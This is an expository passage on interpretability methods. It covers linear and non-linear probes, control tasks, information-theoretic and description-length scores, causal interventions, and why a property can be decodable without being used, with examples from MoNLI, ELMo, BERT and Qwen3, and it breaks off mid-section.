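# Probes and causal interventions as tests of which reasoning route a language model uses

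## What it means for a model to use one reasoning route

Probes and causal interventions are methods for finding out how a language model arrives at its answers. A language model is a neural network that predicts what text or label should follow its input. Its developers choose the design and the training data, but training sets the network's weights, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. The same correct answer can therefore come from different procedures. Given one sentence about pugs and another about dogs, a model might compute that every pug is a dog and derive its answer from that, or it might have stored the right label for that pair of words during training.

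A reasoning route is the sequence of intermediate variables through which a model gets from input to answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical answers by different routes. One may rely on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut. The difference matters because shortcuts tend to fail on inputs that don't resemble the training data. A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal numbers to predict some property of the input. In an intervention, the researcher changes those numbers in the middle of a run and observes the effect on the output.

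### Reading and changing activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

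Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the set of initial token vectors, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ add. After the last layer, the model converts the result into scores for possible next tokens or for a fixed set of labels.

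An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. For example, the smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, so a ten-token input produces 120 residual-stream activations, one per token per layer. Researchers can read an activation by recording it during an ordinary run, or change it by pausing the run at a chosen layer and position, replacing the vector, and letting the rest of the model compute as usual. The activations at other positions in that layer stay the same, and later attention heads can still use them, so changing one activation may have little effect even if it carried important information.

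### Two routes to the same label

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built a small dataset for this task, MoNLI. MoNLI is a good running example because they could write down an exact algorithm that solves it.

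The examples come from sentences in SNLI, a large general-purpose inference dataset, with one noun replaced by a broader or narrower one from the dictionary database WordNet. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". Each pair of sentences yields two examples, one in each direction, with one labelled "entailment" and the other "neutral". Negation reverses the direction of entailment. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but with "not" added, the sentence about plants entails the one about flowers. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 have the replaced noun within the scope of "not" and 1,476 do not.

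| Premise noun → hypothesis noun | Relation between the nouns | Label without "not" | Label with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers → plants | narrower to broader | entailment | neutral |
| plants → flowers | broader to narrower | neutral | entailment |

The algorithm, which Geiger and colleagues named INFER, first finds the relation between the two nouns and stores it in a variable called *lexrel*. It then returns the reverse of *lexrel* if the example contains "not", and *lexrel* unchanged otherwise. The abstract property here, labeled Z, is the relation between the nouns.

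A rival route needs no such property. It looks up the answer from stored labels, one for every combination of premise noun, hypothesis noun and presence or absence of "not", as in the table above for flowers and plants. This lookup route and INFER return the same label for every pair of nouns that occurred in training both with and without "not". An ordinary test set, made by shuffling the examples and holding some back, cannot distinguish the two routes if all the noun pairs also appear in the training portion.

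A model's behaviour can rule out some routes. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI alone, it scored 94.4% on the MoNLI examples without "not" and 2.2% on those with it. Guessing would score 50%, so 2.2% means the model almost always gave the label that would have been correct without "not". This is incompatible with INFER and fits a route that only finds the lexical relation. Training on SNLI does little to push a model beyond this route, since only 38 of its examples have negation in both sentences. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples hardly changed the result.

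The researchers then trained BERT further on 1,002 negated MoNLI examples and tested it on 200 others. None of the replaced nouns in the test set, such as "dog", "building" and "ball", had been replaced nouns in the training set. A pure lookup table would have no entries for them, but BERT scored 90.0%, and its SNLI score barely changed.

That result rules out the simplest form of memorising, but not other routes. A model could match an unseen pair to the most similar pair it has stored and copy that pair's label. It could also have two separate mechanisms for comparing nouns, one for plain sentences and one for negated ones, with no shared variable that "not" reverses. Some of the accuracy may not depend on word meaning. A BERT with no pretraining, which therefore knew almost nothing about the nouns, still got 62.3%, and Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign of statistical artefacts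 in the data. They called success on unseen nouns "weak" evidence that a model computes the lexical relation internally, because there is no formal link between passing a generalisation test and having a particular internal structure.

This is also true of newer models. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, repeated the negated half of the test. The larger version of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, trained on SNLI alone, both scored 6.0%. Two small Llama 3.2 models, prompted without examples, scored 43.5% and 48.5%, about what guessing would give. Encoders like BERT score almost perfectly after direct training on the task, so a high score is weak evidence of which route produced it.

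In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which a model must find the one assumption about the same event as a claim, then check whether both are affirmed or both negated. Of seven open-weight models, three passed all the behavioural tests with more than 85% accuracy. The best documented of them, Qwen3-8B, got 98.9% right with two irrelevant assumptions in the prompt. Adding or removing a negation in the relevant assumption shifted its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. This behaviour fits the hypothesised algorithm very closely, but Doan and colleagues still wrote that these results "do not identify the underlying mechanism", and went on to intervene on the activations.

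### Three claims about a property

"The model uses the lexical relation" can mean several things, and the evidence required differs for each.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations better than a suitable baseline. The relation between two nouns could be decodable even if the model uses the lookup route and never computes the relation. The model must represent both nouns to find its table entry, and a probe that receives "flowers" and "plants" can learn for itself which term is broader.

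A stronger claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output depends on its internal representation of that property. Testing this requires changing the representation and checking whether the model's answers change. If none do, the claim fails for that site, although the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

The strongest claim is that the representation has a specific role in a named algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats an algorithm as a deterministic causal model, a graph of variables in which each value follows from the values feeding into it. We can set a variable in this graph to the value it would have had on another input. Under INFER, if we give *lexrel* in one example its value from a second example, the answer to the first should stay the same when the two relations agree and reverse when they differ, whether or not the second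 example contained "not".

That last condition separates the role from mere use. If an activation carries the finished label, changing it will change the answer. This looks like use of the lexical relation, because in sentences without "not" the label and the relation always go together. Copying the activation from "not holding plants / not holding flowers" into "holding flowers / holding plants" can distinguish the two. Both examples have the label "entailment", so if the activation carries the label, the answer stays the same. If it carries the relation, the second example receives "broader to narrower" and its answer should change to "neutral". Geiger and colleagues ran swaps of this general kind on their BERT model, and the outcome matched INFER on some subsets of the data.

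A task can have several candidate algorithms, so this strongest claim is always relative to the one the researcher wrote down. A match on the tested swaps rules out only the other candidates that predict different answers for those swaps.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Statisticians had a version of these distinctions before language models existed. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, sorted questions into a three-level hierarchy, from associational (or observational) to interventional to counterfactual. Evidence that answers a question at one level does not by itself answer a question at a higher level. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the hierarchy to research on model internals, using refusal as their example. Chat models refuse some harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model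 to comply anyway.

The observational question is whether a layer's internal representation $h$ is correlated with refusal ($y = 1$) across a set of prompts, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it is, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that refusal depends on it. Earlier layers might encode another concept that affects both $h$ and refusal, which would produce the same correlation.

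To answer an interventional question, the experimenter sets the representation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, written $do(h := \tilde{h})$ in Pearl's notation, and runs the remaining layers. The experimenter then compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference shows that intervening at this site changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show whether this is the only mechanism for refusal, or whether the effect carries over to new jailbreaks.

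A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a model complied with a particular prompt $x_0$ despite its training, we can ask what change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run of the model, and Joshi and colleagues caution that extending it to other inputs requires further assumptions about how the model works.

It is debatable how hard it is to answer counterfactual questions about the inside of a neural network. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that copying an activation from one input to another, a technique called activation patching, performs only the middle step of a counterfactual analysis. Before that step, the analyst must infer from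 the observed run which outside factors produced it. Afterwards, the analyst must hold those factors fixed while computing the new output. They therefore class activation patching as interventional rather than counterfactual evidence.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the input is the only outside factor, and a fixed input with a fixed intervention gives exactly one output. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, likewise treat the network as a causal model that encodes the answers to observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. On that view, one can find out what would have happened with a given prompt by running the altered network on it.

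This second view seems right for questions about raw activations, provided that any random choice of output tokens is also held fixed. The worry raised by Joshi and colleagues applies to questions about abstract properties. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had registered the request as harmful?" has no answer until someone specifies which change to the activations counts as registering harm, because the network's weights do not specify this.

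Observational evidence can therefore show that information is decodable, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Predictions for the claim about a role in an algorithm come from counterfactual reasoning, but researchers test them with interventions over many pairs of inputs, which Joshi and colleagues also count as interventional evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support, often because of verbs such as "encodes". A language model annotated the claims under human oversight, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

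## How a probe works and what its score measures

In 2015, Köhn and Gupta et al. separately trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older systems used to represent words. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes these as perhaps the first probing studies. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) gave the method its other name, diagnostic classification, and used it to find out which of two routes a network took.

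The network read one symbol at a time, kept its memory in a single vector of 15 numbers, and had learned to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). One strategy is to work out each bracket separately and store unfinished results on a stack. Another is to keep a running total and track whether to add or subtract the next number. The two strategies require different values in memory. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the stack strategy holds −1, the value of the current bracket, while the running-total strategy holds 6.

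Hupkes and colleagues trained linear models to predict each strategy's sequence of values from the network's memory. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, predictions of the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, while predictions of the stack strategy's values had a correlation of only 0.52. They concluded that the network roughly followed the running-total strategy. However, the strategy as written doesn't explain why the running total was hard to predict in expressions that nest their brackets to the right.

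### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether BERT's activations carry the lexical relation in MoNLI. We set Z = 1 when the premise noun is narrower than the hypothesis noun and Z = 0 when it is broader. We need inputs labelled with Z, which MoNLI supplies. We then run BERT on every example and record the activations at, say, the two noun positions in each of the 12 layers. This gives 24 sets of vectors, and we train a separate probe on each.

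A linear probe for a two-valued property computes

$$q(Z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum plus $b$ into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible and leaves BERT's own weights frozen. The prediction depends only on how far $h$ lies along the direction $w$. Some interventions change activations along that direction. For a property with more than two values, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per value.

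A non-linear probe replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network, usually an MLP with one or two hidden layers.

The probe's score should come from examples it did not see in training. But if "flowers" and "plants" appear together in both the training and test examples, the probe can memorize the answer for that pair. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in most of its probes by keeping all prompts that share a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers on the same side of the split. Testing many layers and positions also makes a high score by luck likely, so Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers rather than only the peak, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and data splits.

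### The score as information

Accuracy is the most common score, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the labels are. If 90% of the labels are the same, a probe with 90% accuracy does no better than always guessing that label. Information theory offers a scale that accounts for this.

The entropy of a label, $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$, measures how uncertain we are about it before seeing the activation. A balanced binary label has an entropy of 1 bit. The probe's cross-entropy loss, $H_q(Z \mid h)$, is the average of $-\log_2 q$ over the test examples, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

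$$H_q(Z \mid h) = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty about Z that remains even for someone who makes perfect use of the activation. The second is the cost of the probe's own errors, the gap between its probabilities $q$ and the true ones $p$, which is never negative. The loss therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from the entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between property and activation:

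$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h)$$

If Z is balanced and the probe's held-out loss is 0.2 bits, the activation carries at least about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about Z. This bound is approximate because a finite test set gives only an estimate of the loss. A probe would have a loss of 0.2 bits if it gave the correct label a probability of 87% every time. Many software packages report the loss in nats, using the natural logarithm, and 0.2 bits is 0.14 nats.

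Two probes with the same accuracy on the same activations can give very different bounds. A probe that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90% probability to its answer has an average loss of 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.53 bits. If it assigned 99.9% to every answer instead, each mistake would have a loss of about 10 bits, the average loss would rise to almost exactly 1 bit, and the bound would fall almost to zero.

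### Strong and weak probes

A powerful probe can compute a property that the model has not computed. For example, one of BERT's activations might store the lexical relation along one direction and the presence of "not" along another. A probe could be trained on this activation to predict the final label, "entailment" or "neutral", which is the relation, reversed if "not" is present. If the four combinations are equally common, no linear classifier can get more than 75% of them right, and the linear probe with the lowest loss gives every example a probability of 50%. An MLP with a few hidden units can get all of them right, but only by performing the last step of INFER itself. Someone who saw only the perfect score might think that BERT had already computed the label at that layer.

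*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme case. Some captioning systems feed the output of a frozen image model into a language model that is fine-tuned to write captions. The language model clearly learns the captioning task itself, even though one could call it a probe and the captions the property.

A linear probe may be too weak to find information that a model's later layers can use, because neural networks are non-linear. This doesn't apply at the final layer, where the model computes its output with a linear map, so any information that separates one output from another must be linearly available. Davies and Khakzar point out that earlier layers don't have this constraint.

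Pimentel and colleagues argued for always using the best-performing probe, because every probe gives a lower bound on the same quantity and the best-performing one gives the tightest bound. On this view, a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation, so it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has "just learned the task".

They also proved a result that makes this argument much less useful for studying models. If BERT gives every sentence different activations, which is almost certain, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then carry exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language, and its score would be the same for any model that gives each input different activations. Pimentel and colleagues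 accepted this conclusion and suggested that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead.

This conclusion seems right for reasoning routes. The lookup route and INFER can both leave the full bit of information about the lexical relation in the activations, but they may differ in how easily a probe can extract it. Measuring that difference requires limiting the probe, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

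### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, using part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be an adverb. Since linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

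| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real part-of-speech tags and more than 20 points more accurate on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe this powerful could do nearly as well on labels with no linguistic content. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer reduced this memorisation, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, mostly did not.

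Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. They also noted that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same random tag, so no probe can do better than a simple lookup table. The two sides also interpreted the same errors differently. The MLP often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining separate cues for plurals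 and for names, which would misrepresent what ELMo encodes, while Pimentel and colleagues saw such errors as a reason to use a better probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe itself. Its probe works by prompting, so the language model produces the labels. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

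Random labels for words also help little when the property belongs to a whole sentence. The control has to account for whatever the probe could exploit instead of the property. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must detect something besides position.

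### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, included the probe's complexity in its score instead of limiting the probe in advance. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe reduces the number of bits because labels that it predicts confidently take few bits to send, but the sender must also transmit the probe. The description length is the total number of bits needed for the labels and the probe.

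In the "online" version, the sender never transmits the probe. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and then retrain. For $n$ labels with $K$ possible values, divided into $S$ blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

The first block is encoded without a probe, and $q_i$ is the probe trained on all examples up to $t_i$. Suppose we have 1,000 balanced binary labels and two sets of activations, and a probe reaches a final loss of 0.2 bits per label on both. On the first set it needs 10 examples to reach that loss, so the description length is about 10 + 990 × 0.2 = 208 bits. On the second it needs 500, so the description length is about 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. The final loss is the same, but the shorter description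 length shows that the property is easier to extract from the first set. A second version, the "variational" code, instead counts the bits needed to specify the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov repeated the control-task experiment with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, which has no information about context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the online code was longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, it was 515 kilobits for the random tags and 96 for the real ones. Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. Comparing accuracies misidentified the random task for eight of the ten designs tested on the embedding layer, while comparing description lengths identified it correctly for all ten.

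Description length is a good measure of how easily a property can be extracted, but it still depends on the family of probes and how they learn. A small MLP may learn a property from a few examples while a linear probe needs a full bit per label, as in the example with "not". Pimentel and other colleagues later proposed reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities, which shows this dependence.

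### Untrained models and raw input

A probe can score highly even on the output of untrained layers. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word embeddings through untrained recurrent layers, and a linear probe on the output scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, less than a point below the trained model. Random layers scramble information about each word's identity and some of its context without destroying it, so a probe can still learn the tags.

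*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. One trains the same probe on the real model and on $B$ copies with random weights, then counts how many copies score at least as well as the real model. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by $B + 1$, so with 100 copies it can't go below about 0.01. For telling positive from negative film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed this test.

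A third test probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, and a linear probe on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from the random copies was clear. Pythia's layers therefore add some geographic information to its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

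Whether information is "decodable" depends on the baseline. The sentiment of a review is decodable from BERT if the baseline is guessing, but not if the baseline is an untrained network. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two claims by calling information "emergent" from pre-training only if the trained model beats a randomly initialized model with the same architecture.

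Probing an untrained model shows how accurate a probe can be without any computation the model has learned. Training a classifier directly on the text shows whether the property is already obvious from the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with counts of three- to five-character strings. In their study of Pythia during training, He and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the model before its first training step, one given only the prompt's tokens and one given random numbers. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy on their main test sets stayed below 56%, where chance is 50%.

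Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe's loss was 0.23 bits on BERT and 0.39 on fastText, so context added only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. In dependency labelling, which depends more on the rest of the sentence, the gain was 12% in English and smaller in the other ten languages.

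### When a probe fails

Hupkes and colleagues wrote that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Few researchers would now draw that conclusion, and Barez and colleagues list it among the inappropriate uses of probing. If a probe has a loss of 1 bit on a balanced binary label, its lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label is zero, and the true amount can be anything from zero to 1 bit.

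BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the word alone does, because the word can be recovered from them. But in Turkish, the probe's loss was 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.23 on fastText, as if BERT had lost information. BERT's estimated information gain over fastText was also negative in five other languages. The probes were deep MLPs, each the best of 50 training runs, and they still failed to find information that had to be there. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data.

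A failed probe shows that this type of probe, trained on this many examples, could not extract the property at this site. The result is more informative if the same probe succeeds with a similar property on the same activations, because that rules out a fault in the set-up. Such a comparison in the arithmetic experiment supports the claim that the running total was much easier to read linearly than the stack's values, but the network could still have stored those values in a non-linear form.

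## Why a property can be decoded without being used

Suppose a model's activation at some site consists of two numbers, $h = (z, u)$, and the rest of the model outputs $u$. Let $z$ be 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. A linear probe that puts all its weight on $z$ decodes whether the subject is plural without error. But the model does not use $z$ to produce its output, so an experimenter can set $z$ to any value without changing the output.

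The output can correlate with a property the model doesn't use. Let $u$ also be 0 or 1, and suppose $u$ and $z$ agree on 90% of the sentences in a dataset. The output then matches $z$ on 90% of them. A researcher could correctly report that $z$ is decodable and predicts the output, but would be wrong to conclude that the model uses $z$. Changing $z$ while keeping $u$ fixed would leave the output unchanged, which would show the error.

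### Incidental encoding

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its output. Removing a value that no later layer uses doesn't improve the output, so the value can remain. This is especially likely in transformers, because information in the residual stream stays there unless a layer learns to cancel it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not need. They trained several sentence encoders, most of them recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, on natural language inference. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is constant in these pairs, so it cannot help a network tell entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs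 from the full dataset, where tense varies. They repeated the procedure with pairs that had only singular subjects, and again with pairs that had only singular objects.

The probes used a separate set of sentences that included both values of each property. No word that revealed the property appeared in both the probe's training set and its test set. The table shows probe accuracy for a network that averages its states over the words of a sentence. Chance accuracy is 50%.

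| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied (%) | Pretrained word vectors, property constant (%) | Random word vectors, property varied (%) | Random word vectors, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Making tense useless lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.14 points. With pretrained word vectors, the largest drop for any of the four networks and three properties was 2.6 points. The two right-hand columns show that accuracy on tense fell by about 20 points when the networks started from random word vectors instead of ones pretrained on a large body of text. Much of the information the probe found was therefore already in the pretrained vectors before the networks were trained on any inference problems.

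Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding, and they also produced it in an artificial task. Each "sentence" was a string of the letters a and b, and one string entailed another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. The c had no connection with the correct answer, but a probe could detect its presence with accuracy far above chance. When they shrank the network's sentence vector from 600 numbers towards 10, accuracy on the task held steady while the probe's accuracy fell. Networks seem more likely to encode properties incidentally when they have spare room, and current language models have a lot of it. Each residual-stream activation in Qwen3-14B, for instance, has 5,120 numbers.

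These experiments show that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether a task requires a property. They don't quite show that the trained networks made no use of tense. A network trained only on the past tense did not need to learn to use tense, but its output might still change when it is given a verb in the present.

An intervention can show whether a model uses information that a probe can decode. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) studied how BERT chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys near the old cabinet are rusty". Probes could decode the subject's number from the activations of every word in such sentences. But when the researchers changed the activations, they found that BERT relied on this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it. The usual measures of probe quality could not distinguish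 these positions from the rest. Attention heads can spread a fact over a whole sentence even if later layers use it from only a few positions, so a probe can decode the subject's number at words where BERT doesn't use it.

Newer models also encode much information that their answers do not require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of simple coloured shapes and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the sphere's size and material almost perfectly, along with the colours and number of the other objects, although the question mentioned none of these. Keeping such information may be useful because general-purpose models have to support follow-up questions.

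Some of this information even reached the models' output scores, or logits. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly carried information that affects the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. But probes given the scores of more tokens could also predict the sphere's material and size. The material, or something correlated with it, evidently shifts the scores of words that the model has almost no chance of producing. Whether a model "uses" a property therefore depends partly on which output the researcher measures.

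Incidental encoding makes it especially hard to tell which reasoning route a model uses, because the variables of several routes may be decodable at once. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a language model predicted symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The optimal method keeps a running probability for every hidden state. Methods that need less computation use only the last symbol or the last few. Given enough dimensions, a probe could decode the optimal method's probabilities almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, but it could also decode the variables of the method that uses only the last symbol.

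A probe can decode these variables even if the model doesn't use them. They are all functions of the same symbols, so they are correlated, and a probe can estimate them from the activations of a model that only stores the recent symbols. Activation patching distinguished the candidates better. Across the two kinds of sequence tested, the variables with the most consistent effect on the output belonged to a softened version of the method that looks at the last few symbols.

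Networks that are not language models show the same pattern. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Many task variables were linearly decodable. But in a test related to amnesic probing, removing the directions the probes had found hurt performance only slightly or about as much as removing random directions. The networks might still have used those variables through other directions that the probes didn't need.

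### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If probes identified the properties that models use, models with higher probe scores should perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) looked for this relationship in 32 open-weight models released between 2019 and 2024, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2.

Their probes tried to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The best-known of the three, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ such that

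$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations of two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them in the tree. Its score is the share of links it recovers correctly. For behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, and a model succeeds if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

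Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variance in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A probe that predicted which word each word depends on explained none of the variance. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because the score of their control probe, which was built to recover similarities between word vectors that ignore context, correlated with accuracy on irregular word forms, which it should not have predicted.

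They also checked whether the structural probe recovered, in individual sentences, the one link that matters for choosing the right sentence in each pair. They used two difficult sets on subject-verb agreement and two on constructions in which a phrase has moved from its usual position. In three of the four sets, the model and the probe were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of the pairs for most models.

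Across the 32 models that Agarwal and colleagues studied, syntax-probe scores barely predicted grammatical competence, which undermines the habit of treating a high score as a sign of it. This is not evidence that the models ignore syntax, because the study did not intervene on any activations. A model might use its syntactic information very well and still fail on BLiMP because it does not know a word, and two models might encode equally good trees but use them differently. With only 32 models, the study could also have missed a weak relationship.

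### Confounded labels

In the two-number model, the probe decodes the intended property. In real experiments, the label may be confounded with another property, and the probe may decode that one instead. Control tasks with random labels do not detect this, because the probe has learned a real correlation in the data rather than memorised the labels.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model has distinct internal states for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Deductive reasoning applies a rule to a case, inductive reasoning generalises from examples, and abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of an observation. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions of each type, with its thinking mode switched off. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge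 and the abductive ones from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type with 100% accuracy.

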